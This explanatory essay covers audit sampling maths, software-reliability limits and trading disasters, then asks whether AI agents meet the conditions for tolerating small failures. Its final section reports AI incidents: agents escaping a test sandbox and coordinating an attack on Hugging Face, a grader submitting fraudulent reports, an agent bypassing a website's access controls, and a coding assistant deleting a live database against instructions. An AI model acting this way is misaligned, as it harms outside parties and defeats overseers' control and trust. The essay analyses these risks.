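| 10% | 50% | 37 |

The confidence factor that sets these sample sizes is the negative natural logarithm of detection risk. The factor is about 3.0 in the first row and 0.7 in the last.

Practitioners use the model as a guide to planning. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, contains a version of it and warns that it is "not intended to be a mathematical formula" covering every factor. The 50% is a judgement, because nobody has measured whether the controls catch half of all material errors. Multiplying the risks also assumes that they are independent. A manager who overrides a control may forge the documents that the auditor later examines, so both fail together. If the auditor missed every error that the controls missed, audit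 risk in the second row of the table would be 50% instead of 5%.

### What counts as a deviation

A deviation occurs when employees do not carry out a control as prescribed. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable deviation rate of 5% or less when the auditor plans to rely heavily on a control and will do no other tests of it. If the auditor plans to rely on it less, or has other evidence that it works, a rate of 10% or more may be reasonable.

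These rates would be alarming if every deviation caused an error in the accounts, but a payment without the required signature may still be correct. Suppose a company receives 100,000 invoices a year, 1% of them are wrong, and a reviewer who would spot every wrong one skips 5% of the invoices. About 50 wrong invoices get through, or one in 2,000. This estimate holds only if the skipped invoices are no more likely to be wrong than the rest. A reviewer who skips only the invoices from a friend's fake company will have a very low deviation rate, even though every deviation helps the friend steal. For this reason the PCAOB expects auditors to ask why a deviation happened, and to look more widely if the cause was fraud.

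If the company needs two controls to work together, the auditor treats them as one control, so two controls that each fail 4% of the time could together exceed a 5% limit. The auditor ordinarily counts missing paperwork for a selected payment as a deviation. Some controls, such as segregation of duties, may leave no documents to sample, so the auditor has to watch people work and ask them questions.

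The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost of checking everything against the consequences of a wrong conclusion. If that comparison does not justify accepting some uncertainty, the PCAOB says auditors must examine all the data. When auditors check account balances, they therefore examine any single item that could contain an error as large as tolerable misstatement, and sample only the smaller items.

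### How many items to test

Suppose a reviewer fails to check a fraction *p* of invoices. The chance that a randomly chosen invoice was checked is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* such invoices were all checked is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, ten randomly chosen invoices will all have been checked about 60% of the time, so that result is only weak evidence that the reviewer is reliable.

The auditor wants a bad control to have only a small chance of producing a clean sample. If *C* is the confidence the auditor wants, that chance should be no more than 1 − *C*:

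(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sample that will do:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

| Tolerable rate | Confidence | Calculation | Items needed, with no deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.303 / 0.1054 = 21.9 | 22 |
| 5% | 95% | 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4 | 59 |
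| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2.996 / 0.0010005 = 2,994.2 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | 2.996 / 0.0000010 | about 3 million |

At 95% confidence, the number of tests an auditor needs to rule out a small failure rate is roughly three divided by that rate, so ruling out a rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests. For a 5% failure rate, going from 95% to 99% confidence increases the sample from 59 items to 90.

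The PCAOB considers, for example, a sample of 60 with no deviations enough to support a tolerable rate of 5%. It suggests that auditors who prefer to quantify their risk might accept a 5% to 10% chance of trusting a control too much, which corresponds to 90% to 95% confidence. Under the standard, auditors may also choose sample sizes by judgement, but a properly chosen sample will ordinarily be at least as large as an efficient statistical one.

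The formula does not include the size of the population, so fifty-nine items are enough whether the company made 5,000 payments or 5 million, provided the auditor chooses them at random and recognises a failure on seeing one. Testing more items does not help if the test cannot detect the error. The PCAOB points out that asking customers to confirm the debts in the ledger will never reveal a debt that nobody recorded.

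A clean sample also does not show that a control never fails. A control that fails once in 1,000 uses will pass a 59-item test about 94% of the time. This doesn't matter for most payments, because one failure in 1,000 is well within the limit.

### What one failure does

If the auditor tests 59 invoices and finds one that nobody reviewed, the deviation rate in the sample is only 1.7%, but the result no longer supports a limit of 5%. A control that fails 5% of the time would produce one deviation or none in about 20% of such samples, so confidence has dropped from 95% to 80%. At 95% confidence, the auditor can claim only that the true rate is below about 7.8%.

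An auditor who had planned from the start to allow one deviation would have needed 93 items. Testing 34 more now and accepting the control if they are all clean would give a bad control two chances to pass. A control with a true failure rate of 5% would pass the combined procedure about 7.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The PCAOB says that an auditor who finds two deviations in a sample of 60 may conclude there is an unacceptably high risk that the true deviation rate exceeds the 5% limit, even though the sample rate is only 3.3%. A control that fails exactly 5% of the time would produce two or fewer deviations in about 42% of such samples. An auditor who reaches that conclusion can rely less on the control and test more of the account itself, which means moving up a row in the earlier table.

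For a limit of one in a million, a single failure raises the required number of tests from about 3 million to 4.7 million. If the failure is a disaster, testing outside a simulation reveals it only after the disaster has happened.

### Why auditors test some automated controls once

A program that compares each invoice with an order follows the same instructions every time, unlike a person reviewing thousands of invoices, who gets tired, goes on holiday and makes exceptions for people they know. If the program blocks an invoice for 110 tonnes of steel against an order for 100, it should block the same invoice tomorrow. Auditors therefore often test one example of each relevant case, such as an invoice that matches and one that doesn't, instead of a sample of 59.

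This shortcut assumes that nobody changes the program, its settings or the data it relies on between the test and the end of the period. If a programmer can alter the matching rule on a Friday and restore it on Monday, a test on Tuesday gives the auditor little evidence about the rest of the period. Auditors support the assumption by testing the company's general controls over its computer systems. Compact, a Dutch journal, lists these as controls over program development, program changes, access to programs and data, and computer operations. If these controls work and the auditor confirms that the program has not changed, the auditor may carry the result of an old test into later years. Protiviti, a consultancy, traces this practice, known as "benchmarking", to AS 2201.

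Many controls are only partly automatic. For example, a program might list suspicious invoices for a clerk to investigate. Compact explains that the auditor then has to establish that the list is reliable and still sample the clerk's work.

Even a repair can undo evidence that a program is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that fixing one fault may introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. To be as confident in the repaired program as in the old one, its owner has to run it for a long time without seeing a failure from the fix. They also warn that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, so a good record at one site may not carry over to another. An AI agent does not meet the conditions for testing a control only once if its supplier updates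 the model or if it answers the same request differently each time.

### Failures too rare to test for

Software that never changes can still fail unpredictably. Butler and Finelli (1993) write in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is either correct or incorrect, but it receives an unpredictable series of inputs from its environment. If only a few inputs trigger a fault, the failures look random. Testing the program is then much like sampling the work of a forgetful reviewer, but engineers of safety-critical systems want failure rates far below 5%.

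Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this target would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. A tester running one copy would need about three times as long without a failure to be 95% confident that the computer met the target. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait for the first failure falls to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

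They then looked for shortcuts, such as fixing each bug as testers find it and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one experiment they cite, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

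Another option is to have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the computer runs them once a second. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail on the same run at some point in an hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't, it could be as high as 1%. Testers can't easily find out which is true, because a century of testing would probably miss a joint failure that happens once in 10 million hours.

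Such failures do coincide in practice. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working independently tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Two reviewers probably also tend to miss the same misleading invoices, so even without collusion, a second signature may add less protection than multiplying their error rates suggests.

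Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing by asking what a person should believe after a perfect test. Suppose someone starts with no relevant knowledge and watches a program run for a time *t₀* without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An observer can expect a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure only after already seeing a billion.

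A person with good reasons to trust the program beforehand can claim more, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons instead of the test. One such reason is the developer's record, which is weaker evidence than it looks. If a method has produced software of the required reliability in all ten earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini's formula still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next project will fall short. Combining different kinds of evidence helps, but they did not think it was enough. They suggested designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable.

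The difficulty depends on how fast a tester can work. Three million tests of an invoice-matching program take 50 minutes at 1,000 a second, if another program can mark the answers. If a person has to spend a minute judging each answer, the same tests take about 25 working years. Butler and Finelli accept that testers could measure very low failure rates in a system that receives few inputs and is quick to test. They calculate that a system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. They considered even this optimistic, because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to check the answers.

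### Replies to the argument

Software can be much more reliable than testing can prove. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, imagines airliners with 100 critical systems, each of which fails dangerously once every 10,000 hours. That is about the best rate that people commonly believe testing can demonstrate. It would cause around 500,000 fatal accidents a year, whereas the actual number of airliner accidents, from all causes, was about 40.

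Bishop argues that a regulator could accept software on weaker test evidence if two other things are true: most failures do not cause accidents, and engineers repair the faults that failures reveal. If the software has *N* dangerous faults, each failure leads to an accident with probability *p*(acc), and each attempt to remove a fault succeeds with probability *p*(fix), then

expected accidents over the life of the fleet ≤ *N* × *p*(acc) / *p*(fix)

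In his example, the fleet has one dangerous fault, one failure in 1,000 causes an accident, and one repair attempt in ten succeeds. If the operators ground the fleet during each repair, the expected totals are ten failures and 0.01 accidents. If they keep flying and each repair takes three months, the expected number of accidents is about 0.02. Averaged over five years of use, that is close to one accident in a billion hours, about a hundredth of the rate without repairs.

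This is a good reply for systems in which a failure usually leaves time to recover, but it depends heavily on *p*(acc). If every failure caused an accident, the same formula would allow ten accidents instead of 0.01. Bishop also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults, whereas Littlewood and Strigini thought nobody could ignore the possibility of new faults in safety-critical software. Bishop concedes that early users may face more risk than later ones, and that regulators did not accept this kind of argument when he wrote.

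In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judged that the basic message of their earlier paper still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but testers then had to worry more about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the results was correct. They also said they had proposed no fixed limit, although their work was commonly read as saying that nobody can ever demonstrate a failure probability below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They thought it absurd to apply the same limit to a few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system and to a national air traffic network. Strigini was no more optimistic in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), where he describes expensive analyses that support claims of very rare accidents as "so often wrong".

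### How reliable are the auditors' opinions?

Auditors rarely need to prove anything as rare as a flight computer's failure, but they do not always gather enough evidence for the easier claims they make. PCAOB inspectors re-examine a selection of audits every year. Their most serious published finding, in Part I.A of each report, is that the auditor signed an opinion on the accounts, the company's internal control or both without sufficient evidence. The latest results, for inspections in 2025, came out in August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency:

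| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| *Four largest firms combined* | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Smaller firms also have high error rates. The PCAOB found problems in 39% of all the audits it inspected in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025).

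These percentages do not measure how often an audit opinion is wrong. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so applying the sample-size formula to the 8% would not give a valid estimate for audits in general. An auditor can also do too little work on accounts that happen to be correct. The profession's Center for Audit Quality makes both points, and they are right, although it has an interest in making them.

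The sudden fall in the rate at the largest firms, from 20% to 8%, is harder to interpret. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and puts the chance that random variation explains the fall at one in 14,000. An AI model calculated the one-in-14,000 figure and the author checked it. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The author suspects a more lenient regulator, because the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, but calls this speculation. The odds make luck an unlikely explanation, but they don't show whether the audits or the inspections changed.

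Companies that later correct their accounts provide a different check, because their errors are known. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies whose original errors they could link to weak controls. A company is supposed to warn investors of a material weakness before it causes an error, but only a minority of these companies had reported theirs during the period when their accounts were wrong. The sample includes only companies whose controls had failed, so it cannot show what share of all clean opinions are mistaken.

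## When is it safe to tolerate small failures?

Tolerating small failures is sound under five conditions:

1. A single failure can cost only a limited amount.
2. Failures are largely independent of one another.
3. Somebody finds them before they accumulate.
4. Somebody can make good the loss.
5. Whoever accepts the risk also bears it.

Ordinary payment errors usually meet all five. A company that pays 100,000 invoices a year can tolerate 50 wrong ones if each costs about $500. If one employee could release a payment of any size, the same 50 errors might cost $25,000 or bankrupt the company, so the failure rate is informative only when the cost of one failure is capped.

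A ceiling is not enough if many failures can happen at once. Suppose a company makes a million payments a year and each has a 1% chance of a $20 error. If the errors are independent, there will be about 10,000 a year, and almost always between 9,700 and 10,300. Now suppose instead that all the payments depend on one price table, which has a 1% chance each year of being wrong by $20. The average number of errors and the size of each are the same, but in 99 years out of 100 there are no errors, and in the other year there are a million, which cost $20 million.

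The time it takes to find an error matters because the total loss is the cost per failure times the failures per hour times the hours until somebody stops them. Errors that cost $200,000 a year add up to about $17,000 between monthly checks. Software that repeats a $20 error 1,000 times a second loses $72 million in an hour, so a monthly check would come far too late.

Finding an error helps less if nobody can repair the damage. A supplier can return a duplicate payment, and a profitable company can absorb one that the supplier keeps. But a company can't cover a loss larger than everything it owns, and some harm isn't financial.

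The last condition is about incentives. If a company has $50 million of its own money and a failure would cost $100 million, its owners can lose only $50 million, and its creditors or customers lose the rest. Owners who compare the price of a control with their own expected loss will count only half the harm. An employee whose bonus rises with profit but cannot fall below zero may count even less.

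### Two processes that each lose $200,000 a year

Suppose one process makes an average of 10,000 independent errors a year that cost $20 each. Another has a one-in-500 chance each year of losing $100 million and otherwise loses nothing. Both lose an average of $200,000 a year.

| | 10,000 errors of $20 | One-in-500 chance of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $200,000 | $200,000 |
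| Loss in a typical year | About $200,000 | $0 |
| Standard deviation | About $2,000 | About $4.5 million |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | About $205,000 | $20 million |
| Chance of ten years with no loss | Practically zero | 98% |

The fourth row shows the *expected shortfall*, which is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, here the worst 1% of years. The rare disaster happens in one year in 500, or a fifth of that 1%, so its expected shortfall is a fifth of $100 million, or $20 million. This is about 100 times the expected shortfall of the small errors, although the average losses are equal.

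A company that minimises the cost of controls plus expected losses will treat the two processes alike. For either one, it will pay $150,000 a year for a control that prevents every loss, but not $300,000. That limit is sensible for the $20 errors. For the rare disaster, many companies would pay the $300,000, just as they buy insurance that costs more on average than it pays out. A company that loses $100 million may not survive through the years without a disaster that would bring its average loss down to $200,000.

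If their disasters are independent, an insurer with 500 such clients can expect about one claim a year, so the average is much more useful to the insurer than to a single client.

Because the disaster is rare, it is also hard to tell a careful manager from a careless one. A manager who removes a useful control and stays for ten years has a 98% chance of leaving with a record of lower costs and no losses.

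### When past losses are a poor guide

The one-in-500 chance in this example is known exactly, but real companies have to estimate such chances from their records. Those estimates can be badly wrong if losses are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few very large losses make up much of the total.

Suppose a company's losses are at least $10,000 each, and the probability that a loss exceeds *x* dollars is

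P(loss > *x*) = (10,000 / *x*)^1.1

Half of the losses are below $19,000, but the average is $110,000. Only about one loss in 160 exceeds $1 million, yet those losses account for 63% of the average.

Now suppose the company has ten losses a year and has kept records for twenty years. There is about an even chance that none of its 200 losses exceeded $1.7 million. Losses above that size make up about 60% of the true average, so about half of all companies in this position would have no record of the losses that contribute most to it. Most of them would underestimate the average, and those that happened to have smaller losses would feel safer.

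Fitting a formula to the records does not solve the problem, because with 200 losses a statistician could estimate the exponent only to within about 0.15 either way. If the exponent is 1.25, the average loss is $50,000. If it is 1.0 or below, the formula gives an infinite average. Real losses are finite, so in that case the average depends on the size of the largest possible loss, which the company has never seen.

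An enforceable limit is more useful than a longer record. If the company can guarantee that no loss exceeds $1 million, the average loss falls from $110,000 to about $47,000, and nobody has to estimate losses above the limit. These numbers are invented, and many kinds of loss are not heavy-tailed. An error in one employee's monthly pay, for example, usually can't exceed a few thousand dollars. Trading losses can grow much larger because a trader can keep adding to a losing position.

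### Barings, 1995

Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, ruined Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. He was authorized to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges by buying on one and selling on the other, which managers considered low-risk. He also made unauthorized bets on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices, and hid his losses in secret accounts.

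The Chancellor of the Exchequer presented the findings of the Board of Banking Supervision's official inquiry into Barings to Parliament in July 1995. The bank's hidden losses were more than £20 million at the end of 1993, more than £200 million at the end of 1994 and £827 million after the collapse on 26 February 1995 (Hansard, 1995). The cost of closing the positions brought the total to £927 million, against capital of about £350 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). A quarter of the gross losses arose on a single day. The bank might have survived if somebody had discovered the losses in December 1994.

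Barings had internal auditors, a credit committee and external auditors, but it lacked segregation of duties, because Leeson ran both the trading and the back office that processed the paperwork. The internal auditors recommended in 1994 that he give up the back office, but managers did not act. London sent money to Singapore without checking the requests against known trades. Managers believed they were lending clients more than £300 million, although those clients had provided only about £31 million in collateral. The Singapore firm of Coopers & Lybrand, the accountants who wrote COSO's framework, judged the subsidiary's controls satisfactory.

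Warnings also came from outside the bank. The Independent reported that the Singapore exchange asked about a $100 million discrepancy in Leeson's secret account on 5 January, seven weeks before the collapse.

Barings applied the standard badly. It failed to separate trading from record-keeping, which is one of the most basic controls and one its own auditors had asked for. The bank's draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million, so materiality under the 5% convention would have been about £5 million. A year earlier, Leeson had already hidden losses of four times that amount, which were still only about 6% of the bank's capital. If controls designed to catch material errors had worked, they would have stopped him long before he could destroy the bank.

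The inquiry reached a similar conclusion about banking regulation, as distinct from the bank's own controls. It found that the regulatory framework needed to be applied better but did not need fundamental change. Gordon Brown, speaking for the opposition, replied that the structure itself was flawed. He also cited the inquiry's report to point out that senior executives' pay depended heavily on profits from derivatives, the type of contract Leeson traded. The executives who failed to question Leeson's remarkable profits therefore stood to gain from them, while investors in Barings bore much of the loss.

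### Société Générale, 2008

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, was also supposed to make small profits from offsetting trades. The bank's internal investigation report, *Mission Green* (2008), describes how his unauthorised bets grew. They did not exceed €135 million in 2005 and 2006, but by June 2007 he had bet €28 billion on a fall in share indexes. He ended that year with a hidden profit of €1.5 billion. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he bet €49 billion on a rise. The bank discovered the position that weekend and closed it within three days at a loss of €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after deducting the hidden profit.

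Kerviel's desk had a market risk limit of €125 million. The limit applied to the net position (purchases minus sales), so he entered fictitious trades that appeared to cancel out the real ones. The investigators counted 947 of these. He often gave them a start date far in the future, because nobody would ask the other party to confirm such a trade until shortly before that date. He then cancelled them before anyone asked.

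According to the investigators, staff in the support and control departments nearly always carried out the controls their procedures required. The investigators found only three cases where staff had not followed a procedure that might have exposed the fraud. But the bank had no control over cancelled or modified trades, trades with a deferred start date or positions with a very high face value. An auditor who tested 59 examples of the existing checks might well have found no deviations, but the test would not have revealed these gaps, because a tolerable deviation rate applies only to controls that exist.

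Kerviel's supervisors performed much worse. His desk had no direct manager from 12 January to 1 April 2007, when his large bets began, and the new manager did not examine the desk's trades in detail. In November 2007, Eurex, a derivatives exchange, wrote to the bank about purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours, but his manager did not react. Mediapart reports that Kerviel always insisted his superiors knew what he was doing, which they denied.

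French officials were harsher about the controls. Accountancy Age's *Bank of France governor slams SocGen's controls* quotes the governor, Christian Noyer, as telling senators that none of the controls seemed to have worked as they should. Finextra's *Government report alleges risk and security failures at SocGen* reports that inspectors had recommended stronger security in 2006 and 2007. According to Revue Banque, the banking regulator reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million for failures of internal control. The bank's account of its own staff deserves some caution, although the bank is frank about the missing controls and weak supervision.

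Société Générale also applied the standard badly. The PCAOB's definition of a deficiency, for example, includes a control that a company needs but doesn't have. But this is a weaker defence of the standard than it was for Barings, where the auditors had already named the missing control. At Société Générale, somebody would first have had to work out how a trader might use cancelled trades. Past losses would not have helped, because Kerviel's bets had made money until the month in which he was caught. Kerviel also bore very little of the risk he took. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008) states that he asked for a bonus of €600,000 for 2007 and obtained €300,000.

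### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program failed on 1 August 2012, though nobody at Knight was hiding anything. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, explains how it failed.

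The program ran on eight servers. In late July a technician installed new code but missed one server, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had once counted the shares traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and did not retest the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, new orders activated the function on the eighth server, and it kept trading because it could no longer detect when an order was complete.

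In about 45 minutes the program turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares short. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight's controls against erroneous orders applied only before orders reached the faulty program. No control compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the trading when the account exceeded it. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

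The company also had time to prevent the loss. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error in the program. Staff did not act on the emails, which had not been designed as alerts. Once trading began, the technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the failure worse by activating the old function on those servers too.

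Other traders bore some of the consequences. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Some people got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

The legal standard was close to reasonable assurance. An SEC rule required brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of their access to the market, and the SEC found that Knight's were not. It noted that a second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. This is strong evidence that Knight applied the standard badly, since the check would have taken another technician only a few minutes.

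Knight had reviewed its controls before the accident, but according to the SEC (2013), the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Knight should also have asked what would happen if the program malfunctioned. In an earlier accident, in October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without considering whether a different system could also send erroneous orders. Tolerating a small failure is less valuable if the company learns so little from it.

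### How good is the "badly applied" defence?

Investigators who look hard enough after a disaster will nearly always find a control that would have prevented it. One was missing in each of these cases: a separate back office, a check on cancelled trades, a second technician. Defenders of the standard are right that better-run companies would have avoided the losses. But if every missing control counts as bad application of the standard, no loss could ever count as evidence against it.

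A fairer test of the standard is what happens when people apply it as imperfectly as they usually do. COSO lists human error among the limitations of any control system, and most of the mistakes here were ordinary. Managers left a job vacant or put off an auditor's recommendation, and a technician missed one server in eight. In a payments department, mistakes like these might cost a few thousand dollars. They ruined Barings and nearly ruined Knight because no automatic limit stopped the positions from growing.

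COSO's framework would have supported such a limit, but it lets managers decide how much risk is acceptable and which controls to use. That freedom does little harm when the five conditions hold. When the loss from a single failure can exceed a company's capital, the framework depends on managers recognising this beforehand, and the managers at Barings and Knight did not. Three famous disasters cannot show how often managers make this mistake, because official inquiries rarely examine companies with equally weak controls but better luck.

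### COSO's exception for external events

In COSO's airline example, internal control can assure managers that they will know how far they are from their punctuality target, but not that they will meet it. COSO makes this exception when external events may significantly affect an operating objective and the organisation cannot reduce their impact to an acceptable level.

COSO narrowed the exception in response to public comments on its draft. The exception does not cover external reporting or compliance with the law because, in COSO's view, success in these areas depends on activities the organisation controls.

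COSO lists "maintaining safe operations" alongside market share and return on investment as an objective that is not always within an organisation's control. Read literally, this means that even an effective control system may assure directors only that they know how safe their operations are, not that the operations are safe.

The exception would not have excused any of the three companies. Barings could have limited how much Leeson bet on Japanese share prices, even though it could not control the prices themselves. Knight's fault arose entirely within the company. An organisation that cannot prevent an external event can often limit its exposure to it, and under COSO's wording, it must consider whether it can do so before relying on the exception.

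Knowing current performance is also much less useful when failures are rare and large. An airline that learns in March that only 80% of its flights are leaving on time can change its schedule in April. But if a company had a one-in-500 chance each year of losing $100 million, its directors would receive a report of zero losses almost every year, and the first report of a loss would arrive after the money was gone.

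## Do AI agents meet those conditions?

An AI agent can meet the conditions if its job is small enough. Suppose a shop lets an agent refund up to $50 per customer from a budget of $1,000 a day, and a clerk reviews the refunds every evening. Even if every refund is wrong, the shop loses at most $1,000 before the clerk checks them, and the shop itself bears the loss. Agents that have passwords, internet access and hours to work unattended fit the conditions much less well, and they account for many of the failures that AI developers disclosed in 2026.

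### How much one failure can cost

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separately measured how often agents break rules and how much harm each violation does. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two sets of tasks, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Another AI model checked the transcripts for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and cases where a customer persuaded the agent to break the airline's policy.

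The researchers gave each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. Expected harm per task is then

P(violation) × average severity of the violations

The newest and most capable models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were low or moderate in severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common failure. This helps companies that use agents for small transactions, because they can cap a refund.

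However, expected harm is an average, so it does not distinguish many small failures from one disaster. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score, since an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. Their scale also stops at 1, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as a mild one, whereas real losses have no upper limit unless someone sets one.

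Telling an agent not to do something does not impose a ceiling. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. If the assistant had lacked permission to delete the database, the instruction would have mattered much less.

The airline test is also too small to rule out rare severe violations. It has 26 tasks, and each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions, for a total of 130 runs. If an agent committed no severe violation in 130 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Because these runs repeat the same 26 tasks, they are weaker evidence than runs of 130 different tasks would be.

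### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

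METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

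Like errors from a single faulty price table, these failures were not independent. One agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others, so OpenAI could see no attack in one test and 700 attackers in another. The agents could also recruit each other, which payments cannot do.

They also had a common cause. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents involved were also copies of one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. During training, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded the model for some forms of cheating.

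The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. They also took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. That caution may explain why the damage was limited, but Hugging Face could not have relied on it.

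AI models that check other models can fail at the same time as the agents they check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes an OpenAI agent that got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader marked some of the agent's responses incorrect and others correct. In another incident on 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings. A company that uses one model to review another therefore can't multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail, just as it can't for two people who tend to miss the same misleading invoice.

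### Small risks over many steps

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one task. If it has a chance *h* of taking a harmful action at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

When *h* is 0.001, or one in a thousand, the risk grows as follows:

| Steps | Chance of at least one harmful action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
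| 100 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

An auditor would be very satisfied with a control that failed one time in a thousand. But to keep the risk of a harmful action in a 200-step task below 1%, a company would need an agent that acted harmfully in fewer than about one in 20,000 steps.

The chance *h* may change from step to step. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the unauthorised communication when their tasks were harder and when it let them work for longer. If *h* doubled after the hundredth step, the risk over 200 steps would be 25.9% instead of 18.1%. Failures may also cluster, so that one run contains several harmful actions and many runs contain none. For the same average number of harmful actions, clustering means that fewer tasks go wrong, but those that do contain more harmful actions on average.

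These risks are easier to tolerate if somebody notices the first harmful action before the agent takes many more. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, often did not notice such actions until long afterwards. The dates below come from OpenAI, Forlini, SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) and a letter from members of Congress to Anthropic that the Office of Rep. Casar published.

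| What the agent did | When | When the developer found out |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into an outside system (early version of Claude Opus 4.6) | January | August |
| Gained access to an outside organisation's systems (Claude) | April | Late July |
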